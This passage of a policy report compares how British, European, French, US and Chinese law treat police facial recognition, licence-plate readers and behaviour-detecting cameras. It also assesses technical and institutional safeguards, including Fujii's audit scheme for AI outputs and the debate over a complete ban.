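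The law would also require police to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area." In Croydon, roughly one passer-by in 1,460 was on the watchlist, so officers could truthfully say that wanted people might be on almost any busy street. If Parliament instead required that a particular person be *likely* to be there, the law would rule out most of the Met's current scanning.

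The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies, which could include councils such as Preston and North Tyneside. However, EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only limited safeguarding uses outside law enforcement.

None of this is law yet, and on November 17 William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity, who would enforce the code for businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Eight days later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into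 police technology, according to its *New inquiry* (2026).

### A protester on the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on the question of necessity, which the London claimants did not raise. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 rubles, then about 280 euros, for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly assembled object."

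The applicant in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) believed that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from pictures and then to find him on the metro's cameras. He couldn't prove it, and Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The judges accepted his account because they saw no other convincing explanation for how officers had identified him so quickly. If they had insisted on firmer proof, a government could have defeated such claims by keeping no records.

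The judges unanimously found violations of Articles 8 and 10. They strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law but based their decision on whether Russia's actions were necessary. Glukhin had been peaceful and endangered nobody, and his offense was minor. The judges held that facial recognition needs a high level of justification, and that live facial recognition needs the highest. They also warned that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting.

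*Glukhin* makes it very hard to defend a police search for a peaceful demonstrator, however clear the rules, but it does not forbid a search for one who has thrown a bottle at someone. Russia left the Convention system in 2022, so the ruling gives little protection to people in Moscow. It matters more in London, where judges have to take such rulings into account, and in the EU, whose members are all parties to the Convention.

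### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Unlike British law, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public, except for a few purposes. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2, 2025. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by their bodily features, without their active involvement. The definition of real time includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute before they run the search.

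The exceptions allow police to look for:

- specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people;
- people who pose a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of terrorism;
- suspects or convicted offenders in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

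Even then, a police force can use the exceptions only if its country has passed a law allowing it to. A national parliament can adopt all, some or none of them, and can set stricter rules.

Suppose police in a country with such a law want to find a kidnapped girl at a railroad station. They first have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority then has to approve the search and check that it is limited to the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police can start immediately, but they have to request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They have to notify two regulators of each use, and they cannot make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output.

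Most of the Met's scanning would fail these tests. A person wanted for missing a court date over a shoplifting charge is not suspected of a listed crime, and EU police may use the software only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people. A standing list of about 17,000 names would be very hard to justify under that limit. The EU's rules therefore protect passers-by much better than Britain's, but they would also have prevented many of the arrests in Croydon.

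The ban covers only law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers must follow EU data protection law, which generally forbids identifying people by biometrics without explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about 2.5 million euros in 2021 for using facial recognition to detect people whom courts had banned from its stores.

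### Searches afterwards and the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act treats retrospective facial recognition as "high-risk" rather than banning it. Under Article 26, police who use it to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime. The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

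This exemption covers one of the most common police searches. If a camera films a stranger smashing a window, officers can run his picture through a database without asking a judge. They couldn't properly do the same with everyone else who marched past the window, because nothing links those people to the offense.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27 and covers systems used in law enforcement. The rules for those systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The approval rule for retrospective searches is one of these obligations, so its start date should move too. The ban on live identification remains in force.

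Until then, police who search recorded footage have to follow national law and an older EU directive on police data, which allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. A Hungarian law shows how much may depend on whether a search counts as live. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition for all petty offenses, including attending a banned assembly, and in the same law made it possible to ban Pride marches. Civil liberties groups argued that officers could get results fast enough for the searches to count as live, which would make them illegal under the Act. If the searches did not count as live, the ban on live identification would not apply, but the directive and *Glukhin* still would.

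Behavior detection faces fewer restrictions because software that detects a fall or an abandoned bag does not identify anyone. But the Act bans software that infers emotions from faces or other bodily features in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It also bans sorting people by their bodily features to deduce their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, with a narrow exception for police. Neither ban covers an alarm that goes off when someone lingers too long.

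### France's temporary experiment

France has separate rules for behavior detection. Its data protection regulator, the CNIL, concluded in 2022 that police could not use video analytics to detect offenses without a specific law. Parliament passed one in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics. The law allowed software to analyze footage from fixed cameras and drones at sporting, cultural and recreational events that faced a risk of terrorism or serious violence.

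A decree limited the software to detecting eight situations: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into closed areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The law excluded facial recognition and any other biometric identification, and it forbade operators to link the results automatically with other databases. A prefect, the national government's local representative, had to authorize each use for a limited time. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that the prefect end an authorization as soon as the reasons for it no longer applied.

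The experiment was due to end on March 31, 2025. Parliament tried to extend it to March 2027 through a law on transport security, although the official evaluation had found the software unreliable for several of the eight situations. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025, but only because it had too little to do with the original bill. That left Parliament free to try again, and a 2026 law preparing for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps authorizes the experiment until the end of 2027.

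An end date is useful because it forces legislators to vote again, as France's did, but a second vote does not ensure that they act on the evidence. The 2030 Games were the justification for the new deadline, yet the experiment will expire more than two years before them unless Parliament extends it again.

### When is watching a "search"?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), judges have mostly used a two-part test to decide what counts as a search. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. If either condition is not met, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, even if the police gain little from watching. A European judge would still weigh the benefits against the intrusion.

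For a long time, this test favored the plain-view objection. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search because anyone could have watched the car on public roads.

The Court moved toward the aggregation argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records, which contained nearly 13,000 location points. The justices held, five to four, that getting at least seven days of such records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. The majority reasoned that people do not expect the police to be able to reconstruct all their movements over a long period, even though other people could have seen each one. But it said that it was not calling ordinary security cameras into question.

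Lower courts have had to decide which camera systems resemble the phone records in *Carpenter*. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes with cameras that photographed about 90 percent of the city every second in daylight. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house. The company kept the pictures for 45 days. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled eight to seven that using these records was a search and was unconstitutional without a warrant.

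The majority was not persuaded that the dots were anonymous. A dot that spends every night at the same address probably represents someone who lives there, and police could compare its path with street cameras and license-plate readers. The earlier example about the station, the pool and the church follows the same reasoning.

### License-plate readers in court

License-plate readers fall between *Knotts* and the Baltimore planes, since they record a car at many points but not between them. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts held that police had not conducted a search by using four readers on two bridges to Cape Cod, because the readers showed only when the defendant had crossed a bridge. It added that using enough readers in enough places would be a search.

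Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 of Flock's cameras, and two drivers sued the city over them in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city, finding that the cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of the drivers' movements. The judge left open the possibility that a denser network would. The drivers appealed to the court that had decided the Baltimore case. The San Jose plaintiffs cited earlier want a court to reach the opposite conclusion about that city's network.

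Under this approach, a city cannot know in advance how many cameras it can add before using the network counts as a search. Courts also tend to examine one city's cameras at a time, even though a police officer may be able to search records from thousands of towns. Reiman's argument that surveillance systems should be judged together applies here. A driver who passes three license plate readers in each of 20 towns leaves 60 records, even if no single town has enough of them to follow her.

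*Carpenter* protects people less from live face scans. A camera that compares a woman's face with a watchlist and then deletes the template reveals only where she was at one moment, whereas the Court was concerned with movements over days. No Supreme Court ruling addresses live facial recognition, so American police may well be able to use it without a warrant unless a state or city forbids it.

A person who stays away from a protest because of cameras also has trouble suing in an American court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue merely because the US Army's monitoring of civilian political activity made them afraid to speak. They had to show a specific harm or a threat of one. In London, by contrast, the Met accepted that Carlo could bring her human rights claim, although she complained about the risk of being scanned rather than a mistaken stop.

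### American bans, repeals and detours

The United States has no federal law on police use of facial recognition, so states and cities have made their own. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its police from using it. Boston and several other cities followed, and Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

Some legislatures later loosened their bans on facial recognition or let them expire. Virginia effectively banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and replaced the ban a year later with a law that permits searches for specified purposes. The software must be at least 98 percent accurate for every demographic group in a federal test, and police may not use it to track an identified person through public places in real time. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at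 the start of 2023. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, but its police went further than the new rules allowed.

Police have also found ways around the bans that remain. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times since the ban, and that Austin's police had received results from a neighboring department at least 13 times. A ban on owning the software does little if officers can send a photograph to another department, so it also needs to cover requesting searches and receiving results.

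Other states require a judge's approval for certain uses. In Washington State, police generally need a warrant for live identification or persistent tracking, except in an emergency or with a court order to find a missing person. Montana requires a warrant for most facial recognition searches and forbids continuous facial surveillance. These laws are closer to the EU's approach, but each applies only within its own state.

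### China's two sets of rules from 2025

China's rules on public cameras mainly restrict private operators. Its 2021 privacy law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when necessary for public security, and requires clear signs. Operators cannot use the images for anything else unless each person separately consents. A shopping mall may install cameras to prevent theft, for example, but may not use them to recognize rich customers without their consent.

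The State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations on public video systems that took effect on April 1, 2025. They specify who may install cameras in public places, require operators to register the cameras with the local police, and prohibit cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Operators have to keep footage for at least 30 days, which ensures that the police have something to search, and then delete it once it has served its purpose. London's Metropolitan Police instead sets a maximum of 31 days for most footage from its facial recognition cameras, which limits how far back officers can look.

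China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security issued rules on facial recognition that took effect on June 1, 2025. An operator must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for using the technology, and must choose the method that affects people least. It must assess the risks beforehand and register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. A business cannot make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work.

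These rules may protect people from landlords and shops that demand face scans, but they offer much less protection from the state. Police acting within their legal duties generally don't need consent, and public security is the reason the law allows the cameras. Neither set of rules requires a judge to approve a live watchlist or a search for a protester. The ministry that helped write the facial recognition rules also runs the police. Hong Kong has its own privacy law, so the mainland's rules do not govern its SmartView network.

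### Three uses under each system

The table assumes that the police run the cameras, that the counter identifies nobody, and that the protester was peaceful and committed at most a minor offense. The European Convention has its own row because it applies in Britain and throughout the EU alongside their other laws.

| Legal system | Counting a crowd | Live scan against a watchlist | Retrospective search for the protester |
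|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Little or no interference with rights | Needs clear rules and the highest level of justification | Very hard to justify after *Glukhin* |
| England and Wales | Lawful under general police powers and data protection law | Lawful if a published policy limits whom and where police scan, and the session is proportionate | No specific statute; police must show that the search is necessary and proportionate |
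| European Union | Outside the AI Act's bans; national law may add conditions, as in France | Illegal unless national law allows it, the purpose is on the list and a judge or independent authority approves | Must be strictly necessary; from December 2027, must also have a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person |
| United States | Not a search | No national rule; illegal in some cities, needs a warrant in some states, probably allowed elsewhere | Usually needs no warrant unless state law requires one; some cities forbid it |
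| Mainland China | Lawful for public security | Lawful for public security, with no judge's approval | No specific rule against it |

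## Which safeguards work, and do they change acceptance?

Many of these laws allow surveillance only if the operator takes precautions, such as deleting faces quickly or having an officer check each alert. Some precautions reduce harm but don't make people more willing to be filmed, while others reassure people without protecting them much.

### Cameras that reveal less

A pedestrian counter can process video inside the camera and send out only a number, such as 212 people at noon. If the pictures never leave the camera, nobody can search them later, share them with another agency or steal them from a server. This addresses the most common worry about police facial recognition in the Home Office survey of 3,920 people. Sixty-eight percent were concerned that someone might misuse or hack the technology, and 49 percent about mistaken identification.

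However, a camera's maker can often add functions, such as face matching, through a software update, so a promise about the camera's design is only as reliable as the control over its updates. A city could require a council vote before any update that adds a function, and have an outside engineer check which software is running.

Blurring hides faces from whoever watches the footage, but the software has to find every face first. If it finds a woman's face in 99 percent of frames, and she is in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, it will miss her face in about three of the 300 frames. One clear frame may be enough to identify her. Blurring also leaves her clothes and companions visible, and if the operator keeps the original video, anyone with access to it can still see her face.

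Statistics about a crowd can be protective too, if the operator makes them slightly inaccurate on purpose. *Privid* (2021) presents a system for asking questions about public video while protecting the people in it. A standard method for this kind of protection is differential privacy, which adds a random amount to each answer. If one person can change a count by at most Δ, the random amount comes from a bell-like distribution centered on zero (the Laplace distribution), with an average size of

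Δ / ε.

The operator chooses ε, and smaller values give more protection. Any answer is at most e^ε times as likely if a particular woman was in the square as if she was not. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the average error is two people, which hardly matters in a crowd of 212. Her presence makes any answer at most 1.65 times as likely. An analyst who could repeat the question a hundred times could average the errors away, so the system has to limit the total number of questions. The added noise also doesn't protect against an operator who watches the raw video. *Privid* does not advocate more public surveillance, but it expects the analysis of public video to continue regardless.

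### Why an outline can still identify someone

Some systems keep only body outlines or skeletons. Yao and colleagues say their college system protects privacy because it judges behavior from moving skeletons and sends no raw video to the cloud. But it also re-identifies people from camera to camera by their appearance, so using skeletons makes its alarms less intrusive without stopping the tracking.

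A moving outline can be enough to identify someone because people differ in build, stride and rhythm. Software can turn several steps of a walk into a list of numbers and compare it with other lists, much as it does with faces. Identification is also possible without an ordinary camera. Software can flatten the cloud of points from a lidar sensor into a silhouette, and methods that work on silhouettes from video should work on these too. Wi-Fi equipment can identify people who carry no phone, because a body disturbs the signals around it. Todt and colleagues reviewed what researchers have inferred from six kinds of sensor.

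| Sensor | Identity | Age and gender | Ethnic origin | Hair color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video camera | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Thermal camera, depth camera, lidar | Shown | Likely | Likely | No evidence |
| Radar, Wi-Fi | Shown | Shown | No evidence | No evidence |

These results mean that a promise to record no faces is weaker than a promise to keep no individual records. A system that keeps only a total, such as 212, stores nobody's outline. The results do not mean that a city could identify everybody by radar. The radar studies included at most 95 people, and telling 95 people apart is much easier than finding one among millions.

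Rapid deletion limits how much an operator can learn by combining sightings over time. But both rapid deletion and blurring protect people much less if the operator keeps the video.

Less revealing designs seem to worry people less, but sometimes for a mistaken reason, as with the German participants who thought lidar and radar could not identify anyone. The Pittsburgh results for anonymous advertising and shorter storage suggest that such designs do not always help.

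Many COVID-19 contact-tracing apps kept records of people's contacts on their own phones to avoid a central database, yet in many countries the apps achieved less than their designers had hoped. Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University argues in *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026) that good technical design was not enough because citizens had no way to check how others would use the information. The apps also had practical faults, such as unreliable Bluetooth measurements, so distrust may explain only part of why they fell short.

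### Notice, and the difficulty of refusing

A sign about a camera gives people a chance to avoid it or complain. The Home Office survey asked people to predict how they would respond to a hypothetical camera with live facial recognition. In response, 17 percent said they would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, and 4 percent said they would avoid it completely. Another 8 percent said they would be more willing to enter, and 67 percent said it would make no difference. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid the area or consider doing so.

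Notice does not reliably increase acceptance. In Germany, Todt and colleagues found that participants became slightly more concerned about video cameras after walking past the sensors. Showing people live pictures of the data improved their awareness but left many misunderstandings about what the sensors could infer. Zhang and colleagues point out that signs are also limited because an operator can apply new analytics to old footage, when it is too late to warn the people in it.

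Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that people cannot validly consent to face surveillance. They build on Nancy Kim's work on which activities people can consent to, given the limits of human decision-making and the effects on other people's autonomy. Their two main claims are that individuals cannot judge the risks, because these are "impossibly opaque," and that individual decisions cannot protect shared interests, such as being able to move through a city without being recognized.

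A shopper can't know who will obtain her face template in ten years or what they will do with it. Even if she could, her agreement to face scanning would affect others. If most customers accept it, the store has a reason to install cameras that also scan those who refused.

The claim about opaque risks may be too broad. People also agree to surgery and bank loans without fully understanding the risks, and few would call all such agreements invalid. The claim about shared interests is more persuasive for streets, where one camera covers everyone, than for a traveler who chooses to unlock her own phone with her face, although Selinger and Hartzog are skeptical of consent in that case too.

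People sometimes consent because they are in no position to refuse. In 2019 a Swedish high school was fined for tracking attendance with facial recognition, even though it had obtained consent. Opting out is also difficult, because a system has to recognize people in order to ignore them, so they must first give the operator a photograph or some other identifier. Asking for consent in advance does not avoid this problem, because the software may have to measure every face to find the people who agreed.

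Many people want a right to refuse facial recognition. In an older British survey reported in IFSEC Global's *UK and US citizens back automatic facial recognition by police*, 46 percent wanted to be able to opt out, as did 56 percent of people from ethnic minorities. If individual refusal is impractical, groups could decide together. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "collective consent assemblies" for online data, partly because information about one user often reveals something about others. A neighborhood could use a similar assembly to decide about a camera, though it would still have to work out what to do for residents who were outvoted.

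### Assistants that answer for people

Even where people can refuse, constant requests would wear them out. The Pittsburgh participants each judged about 19 scenarios in ten days. At that rate, a person would face nearly 700 decisions a year, even though the app asked about only some of the places people went.

Zhang and colleagues propose privacy assistants, phone software that would learn which uses of cameras a person objects to. It could notify people only about the uses they care about and help them accept or refuse those uses. One design only passes on each notice, another recommends an answer for the person to confirm, and a third answers some requests on its own. An earlier assistant for Android phones asked users a few questions and then recommended which apps should have access to their data. Users in a trial valued the help, but people disagree about how much control they would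 give up to save effort.

To work with such an assistant, a camera operator would have to:

- publish the camera's location, purpose, software, storage time and recipients in a form that phones can read, and update this whenever the software changes;
- accept an answer from the phone and link it to the right person in the footage;
- stop the analysis she refused, and pass her refusal on to anyone who receives the footage.

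To link an answer to the right person, the system has to identify her, even if she wants to be left alone. Operators would also have little reason to cooperate unless a law required it. European and Californian privacy laws require some disclosure and choice, but Zhang and colleagues note that the laws do not specify how to offer these for cameras. An assistant might help in a gym that uses face recognition to admit members, since the gym can offer them an ordinary card instead. It would not work for a police watchlist, because the people on the list would refuse to be identified.

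### Rules for the people who run the cameras

Most institutional safeguards aim to make an operator think before acting or answer for it afterwards.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | Foreseeable privacy loss and bias | The operator judges its own plan, perhaps after deciding to buy |
| Human review of alerts | Stops and arrests of the wrong person | The reviewer trusts the software |
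| Search logs | Private or political searches | The user enters a false reason, or nobody reads the log |
| Published results | Hidden errors and weak benefits | The operator leaves out awkward cases |
| Public vote before purchase | Surveillance that voters never approved | The police borrow a system instead of buying one |

How many errors human review catches depends partly on whether the reviewers work independently. Detroit and New York require two analysts to review a match before detectives receive it, and both cities forbid arrests based on facial recognition alone, according to VentureBeat's *Some segments of the public support facial recognition use by police*. Suppose each analyst spots 80 percent of wrong matches. If they work separately and either can reject a match, 4 percent of wrong matches will get past both. If the second analyst trusts the first's judgment without checking,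 20 percent will.

The rule against arresting someone on a match alone is also weaker than it sounds. The software picks out the face that most resembles the suspect's, so a witness who sees that photograph may choose it too, even if it shows the wrong person. Reviewers have an even harder task when the original picture was poor, because they can't recover details it never contained. According to a Georgetown report cited by VentureBeat, police had searched with composite sketches and with photographs of celebrities who looked like the suspect.

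Local approval ordinances require an elected council to vote in public before an agency acquires surveillance technology. The agency usually publishes its intended uses before the vote, so residents can object while the technology is still easy to refuse. But an ordinance that applies only to purchases doesn't cover free services, searches by a neighboring department, or new functions on existing cameras.

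Most evidence on compliance comes from violations that someone uncovered, so it shows how safeguards fail but not how often agencies obey them. New Orleans police left cases out of their mandatory reports, officers in San Francisco and Austin got other agencies to run searches for them, and it took a lawsuit to establish that the impact assessment in South Wales was inadequate. Search logs have worked better as evidence, since they exposed the Texas abortion search, although only after the officer had run it.

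It is less clear whether institutional safeguards change acceptance. In the survey that IFSEC Global reported, 49 percent supported the technology on the assumption that safeguards were in place. Without a comparison question that left out the safeguards, we can't tell how many of them supported it because of that assumption. In the Home Office survey, 81 percent of people who completely trusted the police supported their use of facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of those who did not trust them at all. Safeguards might increase support by making the police more trustworthy, but people who already trust the police may also approve of whatever they do.

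Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, found that Americans were comfortable with narrowly tailored government uses even after reading negative information about the technology's accuracy. If bad news about accuracy does not greatly reduce support for those uses, reassurance may not greatly increase it. None of the surveys described here tested this directly by describing the same camera to all respondents and mentioning an independent audit to only half of them.

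### Fujii's spot audits

A log is useful only if somebody checks whether the reasons in it are true. Fujii has worked on this for years. Fujii, Yoshiura and colleagues (2016), in *Abuse Prevention of Street Camera Network by Browsing-History Disclosure*, proposed deterring misuse by disclosing who had viewed the footage. His newer scheme, the Verifiable Record of AI Output, instead controls what leaves the AI system. In *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* it has four stages:

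1. A government agency writes rules, based on public debate and law, that state which outputs are allowed. Software must be able to check them.
2. The AI system prepares an output, such as a missing child's location, together with a declaration of its purpose, its recipient and the facts that justify it. The output waits behind a firewall.
3. An independent body, the Recorder, checks the declaration against the rules and enters its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger. If the declaration passes, the firewall opens. The Recorder does not normally look at the output itself.
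4. Auditors later select outputs without warning and compare what the operator released with what it declared.

The ledger also holds a digital fingerprint of each output, so an operator cannot show the auditors a different, harmless file.

Each declaration includes a score, L, for how likely the output is to comply with the rules:

L = L_purpose × L_content.

L_purpose is the probability that the purpose is legitimate. L_content is the probability that the content is legitimate given that purpose. If either is zero, so is L. In the search for the child, L_purpose is close to 1 if the operator can point to a court's authorization or a parent's request that a police officer has confirmed. L_content is high if the output contains only the child's route and what is needed to protect the child. It falls if the operator adds the movements of everyone who walked past.

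With invented values of 0.95 for purpose and 0.90 for content, L is their product, 0.855. Adding the bystanders' movements to the answer might reduce L_content to 0.30 and L to 0.285. If the rules required L to be at least 0.8, the system could release the narrow answer but not the one that includes the bystanders' movements.

Under the formula, an operator must justify how much information they want as well as why they want it. But a threshold of 0.8 would allow an output with a one-in-five chance of breaking the rules. Fujii leaves open how to calculate the scores in complicated cases, and he would let lawmakers replace the multiplication with another method. Until someone works out how to score real searches, the numbers may look more exact than they are.

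An auditor can detect two kinds of lie by the operator. To detect an exaggerated score, the auditor enters the same facts into a public program, which always gives the same score for the same facts, and compares the results. The program can't detect an invented court order, so the auditor checks the court's own records. Checking records works well for warrants but much less well for claims such as "he was acting suspiciously," for which no outside record exists.

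Fujii told Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, that the expected cost of being caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. If q is the chance that an audit exposes a misuse, S the penalty and B the benefit, then

q × S > B.

If auditors check one output in 1,000 and always recognize a false declaration, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the benefit of making one. Fujii sets no minimum audit rate or penalty and would adjust both with experience.

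Random audits are more likely to catch repeated abuse than a single improper search. If a police chief searched 200 times for his former girlfriend, as one in Kansas did, an audit of 1 percent of all searches would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of including at least one of his. Auditing one search in 1,000 would lower that chance to 18 percent. A single improper search would escape a 1 percent audit 99 times out of 100. San Jose's license plate records were searched 2.5 million times in six months, so checking 1 percent would mean 25,000 audits. At half an hour each, they would occupy about a dozen full-time auditors, which is affordable for a state but not for a small town.

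Audits also create a privacy risk, because auditors may have to look at sensitive footage. *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the scheme, acknowledges this risk and adds large rewards for whistleblowers. The rewards could help with the most serious gap, which is that an operator who bypasses the firewall leaves no record to audit. According to Zorz, operators could also gain influence over the Recorder that oversees them, and the system would enforce even discriminatory rules. Fujii suggests that a judicial body could act as the Recorder, but names no existing institution.

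Fujii counts people as accepting the cameras only if they say that they do and their reason is that they have benefited or come to no harm. They must also not have changed their routes, their search for information, what they say or which assemblies they attend. Someone who says yes because she cannot avoid the cameras does not count. In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents' opinions were positive, but he did not measure their behavior, so the experiment does not show acceptance by his test.

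### Regulation or a complete ban

Fujii designed his audits for streets where cameras can follow everyone continuously. His proposal is a clear example of the view that good enough controls can justify very extensive surveillance. Hartzog takes the opposite view in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, calling facial recognition "the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented" and arguing that a ban is the only appropriate response.

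His argument depends on what happens after the first acceptable use. Faces are hard to hide or change, and cameras can read them from a distance without anyone's cooperation. A benign use, such as finding lost children, gets people used to the technology and puts the equipment in place for other uses. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) explain how the law may contribute. Courts judge privacy violations partly by social norms and disregard very small ones, which the paper compares to the cuts in a death by a thousand cuts. As people get used to each violation, the norms shift, and the next one also seems small. The British judges who called the effect of a face scan on a passer-by negligible, however many people were scanned, reasoned in the way that worries Hartzog and his colleagues.

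*To be a face in the crowd* (Kaplan, 2023) makes a related case for a right to obscurity. Kaplan argues that facial recognition removes the anonymity people have in ordinary video and lets operators combine recordings into detailed psychological profiles. Such a right could support a ban, but a serious need could also override it, as a search warrant overrides the right to privacy at home.

Opponents of a ban point to the benefits it would give up. Live facial recognition in Croydon led police to a man wanted for rape, and in Hong Kong it found a missing person in their eighties. Kugler favors allowing tailored uses and regulating their purposes. Few people seem to want a total ban once they consider the most serious crimes. In the Home Office survey, 8 percent of respondents said it was never acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to look for suspects. When asked about specific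 offenses, only 30 percent of that group still rejected it for all of them, and 54 percent accepted it for murder.

Those answers don't refute Hartzog, who mainly doubts that the technology would stay confined to uses such as searching for a murderer. The dispute is therefore largely about whether limits will last. The evidence that people get used to surveillance is mixed, since the Pittsburgh participants became less accepting over ten days, and some cities have rejected or limited the technology. But the record of compliance gives people good reason to distrust limits that the police enforce on themselves.

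A ban on face searches is easier to check than a list of permitted purposes, because an inspector who finds any face search has found a violation. Under a list, she also has to establish why the officer ran the search. But officers can evade a ban too, and one that covers only faces still lets them track people by gait, clothing or license plate. A ban on identifying or following people by any means would cover those methods, but it would also block a larger number of legitimate investigations.

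The case for regulation is strongest when police search recorded footage for one suspect in a serious crime, a judge approves the search, and an outside auditor can check the reason for it. The case is weaker for permanent cameras that scan every passer-by, because so much depends on the watchlist and who controls it in the future. A complete ban is harder to defend when a child is missing, because a short live search approved by a judge might save the child's life.

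A city could adopt every safeguard described here: a short list approved by a judge, immediate deletion of both faces and video, careful reviewers, frequent audits and compensation for mistakes. Its cameras would still scan people who had no practical way to refuse. The police would still stop some of them by mistake, and more of these stops would fall on groups that the police scan more often or list in greater numbers. A nurse on her way to a march could not tell from the street whether the software had deleted her face, so she might still turn back. A later government could also repeal the rules and keep the cameras.
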